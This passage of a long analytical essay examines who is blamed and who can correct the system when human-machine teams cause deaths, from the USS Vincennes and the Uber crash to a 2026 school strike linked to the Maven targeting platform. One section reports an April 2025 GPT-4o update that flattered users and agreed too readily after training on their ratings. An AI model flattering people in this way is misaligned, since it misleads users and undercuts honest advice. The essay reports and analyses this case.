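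Like the knowledge argument for handlers, Bo's account supports consulting the sergeant but gives her no better claim than the developer or the commander to decide on the remedy. Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes after which everyone involved can tell themselves that someone else was to blame. An inquiry that attributed an error to the whole system, without saying who should have done what, would make that easier.

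### Compensation without blame

The driver's family may need money whether or not anyone deserves blame. In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof writes that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap". International law gives civilians no individual right to compensation when a lawful attack harms them. Crootof proposes that states pay for the harm they cause civilians in armed conflict, whether or not they broke the law. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, much as claims for damages exist alongside criminal law within a country.

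Under this proposal, the family would have a claim whether the harm followed the first error, the ignored report or the declined fix, and they would not have to show which individual was at fault. Matthias had already noted that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

If the state is liable, victims can be compensated whether or not the operator had a say. State liability also removes one bad reason for blaming the sergeant, which is that someone has to pay. A state that pays for every truck may decide that retraining the classifier is cheaper, though the engineering office may not care much if the money comes out of another budget. An army could address that by charging claims to whoever maintains it.

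In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that work on the responsibility gap has concentrated on compliance with the laws of war, although "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On this view, responsibility is a relation between people, in which those harmed by a strike count as human beings and not as data points.

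By this standard, the army could follow every testing rule, pay the driver's family and still fail them if it treated the death as one of the month's false alarms. Schwarz's objection suggests that somebody should be able to tell the family why the driver died and what the army has changed since, though it does not show that operators should help to correct AI systems. The sergeant can explain why she accepted the mark, but she cannot say whether the same thing will happen at the next harvest unless the office tells her what it has done about the classifier.

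## Who has been blamed when human-machine teams failed

In four cases since 1988, people died after a team of humans and machines made a mistake, and inquiries or reporters have worked out much of what went wrong. If people were blamed according to their power to correct the system, most of the blame would fall on whoever designed, configured or maintained the equipment. The only person convicted of a crime so far in any of the four cases was the operator.

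### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that turns radar signals into numbered tracks and displays them to the crew. Aegis was not AI in the modern sense, but the crew knew the aircraft only through the system's displays.

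Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared what crew members remembered with what Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending, and one had read a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread its data.

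The equipment may still deserve some of the blame. Captain Will Rogers's large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it off a smaller display and call it out. The operator who checked the aircraft's code probably left the system listening at the airport after the airliner had taken off, and picked up a military aircraft there. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number in flight and reused the old one for another aircraft, so anyone who typed in the old number would have got the wrong altitude.

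Rogers could hold fire, but the Navy's engineers and their contractors controlled the displays. Fogarty recommended improving them, and the Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The Pentagon nevertheless punished nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

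### The Patriot losses, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard. The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The soldiers believed it was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types used all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had limited information about what else was in the sky.

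Narrowing the criteria would have been a correction much like changing the truck classifier's threshold, and the crew had no authority to make it. The Army and its contractor could have narrowed them before the war. They also had some warning about the identification equipment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the equipment had performed poorly in exercises for years, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

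A hasty restriction may have contributed to the second loss. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado's destruction, batteries kept their launchers on standby so they could not fire by accident. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising the system was in automatic mode and would fire at once. Operating restrictions may be the easiest corrections to make, but they also need testing.

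As far as the public record shows, the Army punished none of the soldiers involved. The British board and the Defense Science Board both attributed the losses mainly to failures of design, doctrine and training, and the Defense Science Board called for less automatic operation and more control by the crew. Blame roughly matched who had the power to correct the system, but it fell on organisations, and no named engineer or procurement officer had to explain why the criteria were so broad.

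### The Uber crash, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. *Bad, mad and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a chapter on civilian harm caused by human-AI military teams, reports that the software classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds and as "other" at 1.5, that it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, and that Vasquez took the wheel almost at the moment of impact.

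Uber had made several choices that left the operator as the last safeguard. To reduce false alarms, its engineers had programmed a one-second delay before the car would brake hard, and they had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. In 2017 the company had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Devitt points out that the second person might have kept the first alert, and that Uber made this cut just as the software was getting good enough to make monitoring it boring. Naval researchers had noticed during the Second World War that radar operators miss more signals the longer they watch, so Uber had little excuse for not expecting its operators' attention to lapse.

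Five days before the crash, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, emailed Uber's executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were frequently in accidents. Much like the sergeant, Miller could see the problem but had no authority to make the company act.

The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Devitt wrongly writes that a judge held Vasquez solely liable. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. When Uber resumed testing, it had put a second person back in each car, removed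 the braking delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on, all changes that Uber, but not Vasquez, could have made before the crash.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, but most exceed 150 and include at least 120 children.

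The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a longer account by Bloomberg. A wall appears to have separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main database that targeteers used, so for about seven years the warning did not reach anyone who could act on it.

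It is harder to say whether AI played a part in this, because the Pentagon has published no findings. In March, Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to tell reporters whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said fixed sites like this one came from lists the military had compiled over decades, and the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets.

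In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review instead emphasized to Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

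People had labeled the school a military building years earlier, and no one corrected the record. No AI model made that mistake in any of these accounts. The officials describe a wrong record passing quickly through software that its users wrongly believed was checking it. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites sources who say that senior commanders, in a hurry to supply targets, bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. This differs from the account in which users trusted software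 to give warnings that it did not give. Both accounts could be true of different people or different programs. But if commanders dismissed warnings, the failure at Minab would have much less to do with trusting machines too much, and much more to do with commanders who had the power to stop and chose speed.

On present evidence, AI probably contributed to the error but did not originate it. That judgement rests on accounts from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies, and the Pentagon's report could change it.

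Several organisations could have prevented the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have updated the record. Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office could have added a check for stale intelligence. Commanders could have slowed the opening assault or kept the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Torpey reports that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch.

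A general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted a first report in April. Cohen's sources say that Central Command held on to the report and restricted access to the interviews, even though commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them. By early July, nobody had ordered the intelligence agency's usual detailed review of the strike. A US official said the investigation had replaced it. The agency also had a recent reason for caution, since its previous director had lost his job after a similar review contradicted the president's claims about earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

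In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor, and no one has reported any punishment. The strongest public finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Its finding is against a state and does not establish which people were reckless.

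The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relays Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have still made dozens of changes to the platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and according to Torpey it has already caught some anomalies. It still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who finds a school in the wrong category needs someone else to change the record. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Palantir added features quickly after the strike, which suggests that asking earlier might have worked.

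### The cases compared

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Uber, 2018 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | The crew misread displays that were easy to misread | Broad missile criteria, poor identification, automatic firing | Software did not recognise a pedestrian; the operator was not watching | An old target record, and people who did not check it |
| Who could have changed the system | Navy engineers and contractors | The Army and its contractor | Uber's engineers and managers | The Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir |
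| What was known beforehand | Little about the display problems, as far as inquiries showed | Exercises had exposed the identification failures | A manager had warned of frequent accidents | An analyst had logged changes at the site; commanders reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Who faced investigation | Captain and crew | Crews, equipment and doctrine | The operator and Uber | People involved in the strike; findings unpublished |
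| Who faced punishment | Nobody | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | The operator | Nobody so far |
| What changed | Research on stress; recommended display changes | Advisers called for more control by crews | Second operator, no braking delay, Volvo's braking left on | New checks in Maven and fresher target reviews |

In these cases, no one with the power to change the equipment is known to have been punished for failing to do so. Yet those same people made the corrections, usually soon after the deaths. An organisation can evidently repair a system without first settling who was at fault, and may find it easier to make repairs than to admit fault.

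Who investigated may explain the punishments at least as well as who had control, though four cases are far too few to prove it. The three military organisations largely investigated themselves, whereas Vasquez faced a county prosecutor and had no institution with a reason to defend her.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the danger to people like Vasquez in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

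Of the four cases, Uber's fits Elish's idea best. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the person in the car, while the company, which had removed her partner, delayed the brakes and ignored a warning, paid a settlement. The fit is imperfect because Vasquez could probably have avoided the collision if she had been watching the road. But an operator can be partly at fault and still fit Elish's idea, as long as she carries far more of the blame than her share of control would justify.

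The *Vincennes* case partly fits the theory. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the machine had worked properly and the crew had made mistakes, as the theory predicts. But Rogers was a captain with authority over his whole ship, and the Navy protected him. The Patriot losses do not fit, since the published inquiries criticised the software and the training more than the soldiers. Minab does not fit yet either. The early claim that humans were to blame did clear the technology, but it spread the fault over thousands of unnamed analysts. Minab will fit the theory closely if the Pentagon's report eventually singles out one junior analyst for the outdated record and passes over the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings.

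Armed forces sometimes punish the people involved. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Devitt, drawing on a book by the journalist Jessica Donati, reports that 12 of the 16 personnel involved received punishments such as reprimands, retraining or removal from command. Devitt treats this as a military crumple zone because nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. That seems partly right. The 12 included a general, so the punishments extended some way up the chain of command, but not to whoever had supplied the aircraft's equipment.

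### "Cooked" operators

Armed forces tend to blame civilian deaths on bad soldiers, who meant to do harm, or mad ones, who had lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds a third kind, the "cooked" soldier, who means well but is in a situation that makes it unreasonably hard to act well. Others may blame these soldiers unfairly. The soldiers may also blame themselves and suffer moral injury, the lasting psychological harm of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

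Devitt, like Matthias, holds that blame depends on knowledge and on the freedom and ability to act. Someone with poor information is not to blame unless they caused their own ignorance. How free the sergeant was depends on what her commander would have said if she had declined ten marks in a row.

Devitt proposes that researchers find this out before a system is used in war. They would take operators through realistic decisions and ask when they felt free to use their own judgement, when they felt capable, and when they felt responsible. An operator who feels responsible for a decision but unable to influence it is at risk of becoming cooked, and designers or commanders can change the arrangement before anyone dies. One weakness of the method is that people can feel in control when they are not. Still, it would probably have revealed that the sergeant did not know what happened to her fault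 reports.

Companies that use AI agents to write and run software do the same on a smaller scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that after an incident, they often blame whichever engineer was on duty, had been watching the system or had signed off on what it did. The book recommends listing exactly what each accountable role can change. If someone answers for more than they control, the company can move the responsibility to whoever already has the controls. For Uber's operator, the list would have contained only braking, steering and reporting.

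### How observers divide blame

Inquiries are rare and political, so psychologists have used invented accidents to test who gets blamed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about cars in which a main driver and a backup driver shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that the public, and juries in particular, would therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

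In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad and colleagues (2024) found that observers blamed a person more for a machine's error when the machine had a manual mode, even if the person had no time or ability to use it. This seems to be partly because a manual mode makes it easy to imagine the person stepping in.

If the same is true of corrections, a formal right to veto an update could harm an operator. Investigators would find it easy to imagine the sergeant rejecting the faulty version, even if she had received it an hour before a mission with no test results. Nobody has tested this, and vetoing software is not much like grabbing a steering wheel. But the risk is a good reason to give operators only the powers they have the time and information to use.

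In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a decision about whether to strike a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Among participants, 72% were willing to judge the AI morally, but only 51% were willing to judge the drone. More than 80% of those willing to judge said that the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. They still assigned blame differently to the human and the machines, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command whose orders could justify the choice. A soldier may therefore receive less blame than a civilian test driver would, which is at least consistent with how the Patriot crews were treated.

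People inside a team can judge responsibility differently from people outside it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Both aggressive and cautious AI advisers influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. With either adviser, the cadets reported feeling less responsible than when deciding alone. An indirect measure of their sense of agency did not fall in the same way, so their reports may not capture everything they felt.

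Taken with the manual-mode experiments, this result is awkward for armies, because an operator may feel that the AI shares the responsibility while observers hold the operator to account for not overruling it. However, none of these experiments described an operator who had reported the fault beforehand and got no answer, which is the most important detail in the truck case. A future study could easily add it.

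### What "if only" can establish

Much of the reasoning about the four cases relies on counterfactuals, such as whether Herzberg would have lived if Uber had left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, or whether the school would still be standing if someone had updated the database. Such reasoning is hard to avoid, but it works poorly for accidents with several causes.

In Minab, a current record, a connected database, a slower assault or a second look at the satellite images might each have saved the school. The test therefore treats everyone who neglected one of these safeguards as a cause, and it provides no way to rank them.

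Judging blame by changing one person's conduct at a time can also clear everyone of blame. Suppose the distant office needs two engineers' signatures to restrict the truck classifier, and neither engineer signs. Each can truthfully say that signing would have changed nothing, because the other's signature would still have been missing.

*AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing causes in systems of several automated agents, shows how often this matters. In 579 simulated accidents, with structures taken from 42 public records of robot accidents, the method found the exact set of causes every time, while changing one action at a time found it in only 37%. Real investigators will do much worse than the method did, because a simulation has a known right answer and a complete record of who did what.

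Failures to act were the hardest to attribute correctly. In 74 further incidents caused by an omission, the one-at-a-time method always blamed the only agent that had acted, which was innocent. Language models used as judges also blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the one that had silently failed in its duty. Because the sergeant acted and the office did not, an inquiry that started from a list of people involved in the strike would name her and might never reach the engineer who left her reports unread.

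This gives some support to Chateigner's proposal, based on an analysis of eight cases, that armed forces should name accountable people in advance. If an army had to name one person to answer fault reports and another to keep each target record current, investigators would know both names from the first day. But naming people can create new crumple zones as easily as it exposes old ones. An analyst who is responsible for a record but cannot edit the database that holds it would be blamed for another failure like Minab without having had the means to prevent it.

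Disasters are also a poor sample, because inquiries study the occasions when operators failed to catch an error, and few people write reports about the times an operator checked again and avoided harming a civilian. The four cases can show that organisations often knew of a fault and had the power to fix it, but not how often operators' judgement makes a system safer, or whether giving operators more influence over a system's correction would improve it.

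## Whether operators' corrections improve the system

If the sergeant had a say in correcting the classifier, it might become more accurate, and the two together might get better at telling launchers from trucks. She might also trust it more or less, and feel more or less responsible for its errors. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A more accurate classifier may fail in places where she has learned to rely on it, and being allowed to adjust it may raise her trust in it even if her adjustments make it worse.

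### Adjusting a model's forecasts

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they had a little control over it. In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and accurate forecasts earned them more money.

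When participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying on their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. This rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2.

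In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made better forecasts than people who could not, but only because more of them used it. In a third experiment, the adjustments themselves contributed little. Participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. In a second round, people chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model within 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 on average, and those who left it alone by 18.2, a difference that could easily be chance. People who adjusted it freely were wrong by about 20 on average, and those who ignored it by 24.5.

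This is weaker evidence against the sergeant's corrections than it appears, because the participants knew nothing about the students that the model did not, whereas she knows that it is harvest time and that the pipes have just arrived. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when a forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks, as in Wood's knowledge argument. The experiments therefore support tight limits on adjustment where operators have only the information the model has, and looser limits where they know more.

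In the second experiment, letting people adjust the model's output by up to 2 percentiles won almost as much acceptance as letting them adjust it by up to 10. In the third, people who had been able to adjust the model also rated it higher relative to themselves than people who had not. An army that wanted its soldiers to accept a poor classifier might largely succeed by letting them make adjustments that had almost no effect.

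### Correcting errors and losing trust

Wood expects handlers to trust a system more if they take part in repairing it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found the opposite in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds and said an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces it identified. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, and 18 photographs contained errors. Some participants only said whether each result was right. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

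The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to grow when the system seemed to respond. They suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them. Correcting boxes had a modest effect, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust.

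That finding has since become less certain. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended the face experiment, reusing some of the earlier data and adding new groups. Its abstract reports that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in the detailed results. People who redrew the boxes did think the system had become worse. Whether participants believed the system was learning from them made no difference.

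In two further experiments, 238 people checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some also corrected the list of words on which the program had based its choice, but this had no detectable effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so participants felt they were teaching the program their own way of thinking rather than correcting its mistakes. That is plausible, though the experiments also differed in other ways. The sergeant's task is more like the face task, because whether a vehicle is a launcher is a matter of fact.

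Lower trust may be good if operators trusted the system too much before. An operator who has corrected the system's marks on fifty pipe trucks and now double-checks every mark may be safer than one who hasn't. But she may also start to ignore correct marks.

The 2026 experiments also show that people are bad at judging whether a system has improved. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, but people checking faces thought it was falling and people checking text thought it was rising. Participants in the 2020 experiment did notice real changes of 20 percentage points, so their impressions have some value. But if the sergeant says the classifier has been better since the last update, the office should still measure its accuracy.

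Neither study tested what happens after the office ignores a report. Honeycutt and colleagues cite 1990s experiments on human teams in which people trusted a decision-maker more when their views were considered, and less when they gave their views and were ignored. If the same is true of an engineering office, asking the sergeant for reports and leaving them unread could be worse for trust than never asking.

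### A better model and a worse team

An update can improve a model and still make its users perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an online game. Players decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with help from Marvin, an AI system whose advice was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also have the computer work out the answer, which neither earned nor lost them money. Always accepting Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average, so players had to learn where it went wrong, for instance on blue squares.

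Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the new version made mistakes only on objects the old one had also got wrong, and their scores improved. For others, it made mistakes on objects the old one had got right. Those players did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the new one's weaknesses.

Suppose that the same payments apply and the sergeant's classifier labels 100 vehicles: 20 pipe trucks, 15 fuel tankers and 65 others. The old version mislabels all the pipe trucks and gets everything else right. She knows this, so she checks the pipe trucks herself and accepts the other 80 labels. The new version gets the pipe trucks right but mislabels the tankers, and nobody has told her.

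| Invented figures for 100 vehicles | Model accuracy | What the sergeant does | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | Accepts 80 correct labels | 80 × 4 = 320 |
| New version, before she learns its errors | 85% | Accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones | 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 |
| New version, after she learns its errors | 85% | Accepts 85 correct labels | 85 × 4 = 340 |

The new version of the model is 5 points more accurate, but the team's score falls from 320 to 20. Once the operator has learned to check tankers, the team gains only 20 points per 100 vehicles over the old version. If learning takes her 100 vehicles, the team needs another 1,500 to make up the 300 points it lost. At 1,000 vehicles a month, learning and recovery together take about seven weeks. If a developer released an equally disruptive version every six weeks, the team would never make up its losses,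 even though each version was more accurate than the last.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

In the example, C is 65 ÷ 80, or about 0.81. It can be much lower when real models are retrained. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's correct answers, with the lowest score coming from one of the hospital models. A first version trained on 200 cases is cruder than most systems in service, so these results probably overstate the usual disruption.

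Developers can reduce it by changing what they train the model to avoid. Ordinary training minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = L + λD

Here D counts the loss again, but only on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily to penalise these new errors. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

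This gives the office a reason to talk to the sergeant before it installs anything, though it doesn't require her to direct the retraining. An update is fully compatible for everyone if it makes no new errors, but developers can rarely achieve that. A more realistic aim is to avoid new errors in the cases where operators have learned to trust the system, and the office has to ask them which cases those are. If it can't avoid an error, it can at least warn them, as a warning about fuel tankers would have taken the sergeant straight to 340.

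Asking is harder when forty sergeants have learned to trust the classifier in different situations. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to individual users. One version improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one kind of user but worsened it by 21% for another. An army that tailored its classifier this way would risk making the trade-off worse for some operators, and engineers would have many versions to test.

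### When feedback is wrong, or teaches the wrong lesson

No one's correction changed a model in any of these experiments. Participants in the first set changed individual forecasts, those in the second saw fake updates, and in the game the researchers chose the update. Honeycutt and colleagues deliberately built a fault into their text program, making it treat "hardware" and two other computing words as signs of a history book, but they never used the participants' corrections to update it.

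Their results give some idea of how often corrections would have been wrong. They excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the program's right answers, or more than a quarter of its wrong ones. In the last experiment this removed 10 of 104 people, all of them computing students who only had to tell computer science from history. Experts doing their own jobs may be more careful, but they face harder cases and have less time. An office that retrained on every report without checking would be training on some of its operators' mistakes.

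Accurate reports of what users like can also damage a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the ratings had probably weakened other training signals that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

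In this episode, training on millions of ratings pushed the model in the wrong direction. A few testers felt a vague unease that turned out to be right, and OpenAI would have made a better decision if it had investigated. The sergeant's reports may likewise be more useful if an engineer reads them and works out what is wrong than if a program adds them straight to the training set.

### Project Maven's first updates

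The American military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video, retrained models in the field almost from the start. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes its first deployment, with analysts working for US Special Operations Command. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time. Analysts corrected its mistakes, which helped it learn, and the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. The figure rose to around 80%.

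Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in the training videos. This is much like the pipe truck problem, and a large gain from retraining on local pictures is believable. But the figures come from the people running the project, with no description of the test. The article does not separate the effect of analysts' corrections from that of the team's other changes, or report whether the refined version got worse anywhere else.

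Users seem to have had a much worse experience. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people. According to the book, special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. The two accounts may count errors differently or describe different deployments, since Government Executive placed its trial in the Middle East, but the Somalia account is still hard to reconcile with steady daily progress.

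Disconnecting the software could reflect the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues studied, or it could be a reasonable response to a system that was wrong more often than right. Either way, the operators seem to have benefited partly from learning when to use it, which improves the team but not necessarily the model.

Maven also let users choose how confident the software had to be before it alerted them. In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), the project's deputy chief said that some operators might want to see only detections scored at 80% or higher, while others might go down to 20% to catch things they would normally miss. He also expected to need different algorithms for different regions, because one tailored to a particular area would not be perfect elsewhere. This supports the engineers' worry about applying one site's fix to forty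 sites.

### Soldiers and developers in the 18th Airborne Corps

Later work on Maven brought users and engineers closer together. From 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform later used in the Minab strike, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed participants and watched soldiers and developers work together at one exercise. The teams followed a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

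On one occasion, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed less well when the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could be better, so they consulted the developers, who quickly improved it for different conditions. This is the closest published example of what the sergeant wanted. However, the account comes from interviews with soldiers and includes no error rates from before or after the change, so it shows that such a process is possible, but not how much it improves the system.

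The soldiers had a say in correcting the model, since they reported the fault and discussed it, but developers built the fix. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps officer in charge of using AI for artillery, set the development goals. He was an experienced artilleryman who also understood AI and military contracts. He was somewhat like the kennel master, who has done the handler's job before deciding how to retrain the dog.

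Probasco reports that, with the system, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The whole platform produced this gain in efficiency, much of it by moving data and approvals faster. The result does not show that soldiers' corrections made the algorithms more accurate, and after Minab it would be unwise to treat speed as a substitute for accuracy.

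### Ukraine

The same corps began using Maven to help Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. According to Kraus, it had to resolve some early technical difficulties, but by May it was frequently passing Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, up to 267 in a day. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, adds that the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. More than 1,500 algorithms were eventually reduced to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

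So one of the largest corrections was to stop using most of the models. Neither review gives error rates for the remaining models, and the number of locations passed on doesn't show how many were correct.

Ukraine has also gathered its own training data. OCHI, a non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored 2 million hours by December 2024, its founder told Reuters. Such footage lets developers train models on the snow, smoke and wrecked vehicles that crews see. But supplying video does not let a crew choose what developers do with it, and the size of an archive does not measure how much a model has improved.

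### Which powers the evidence supports

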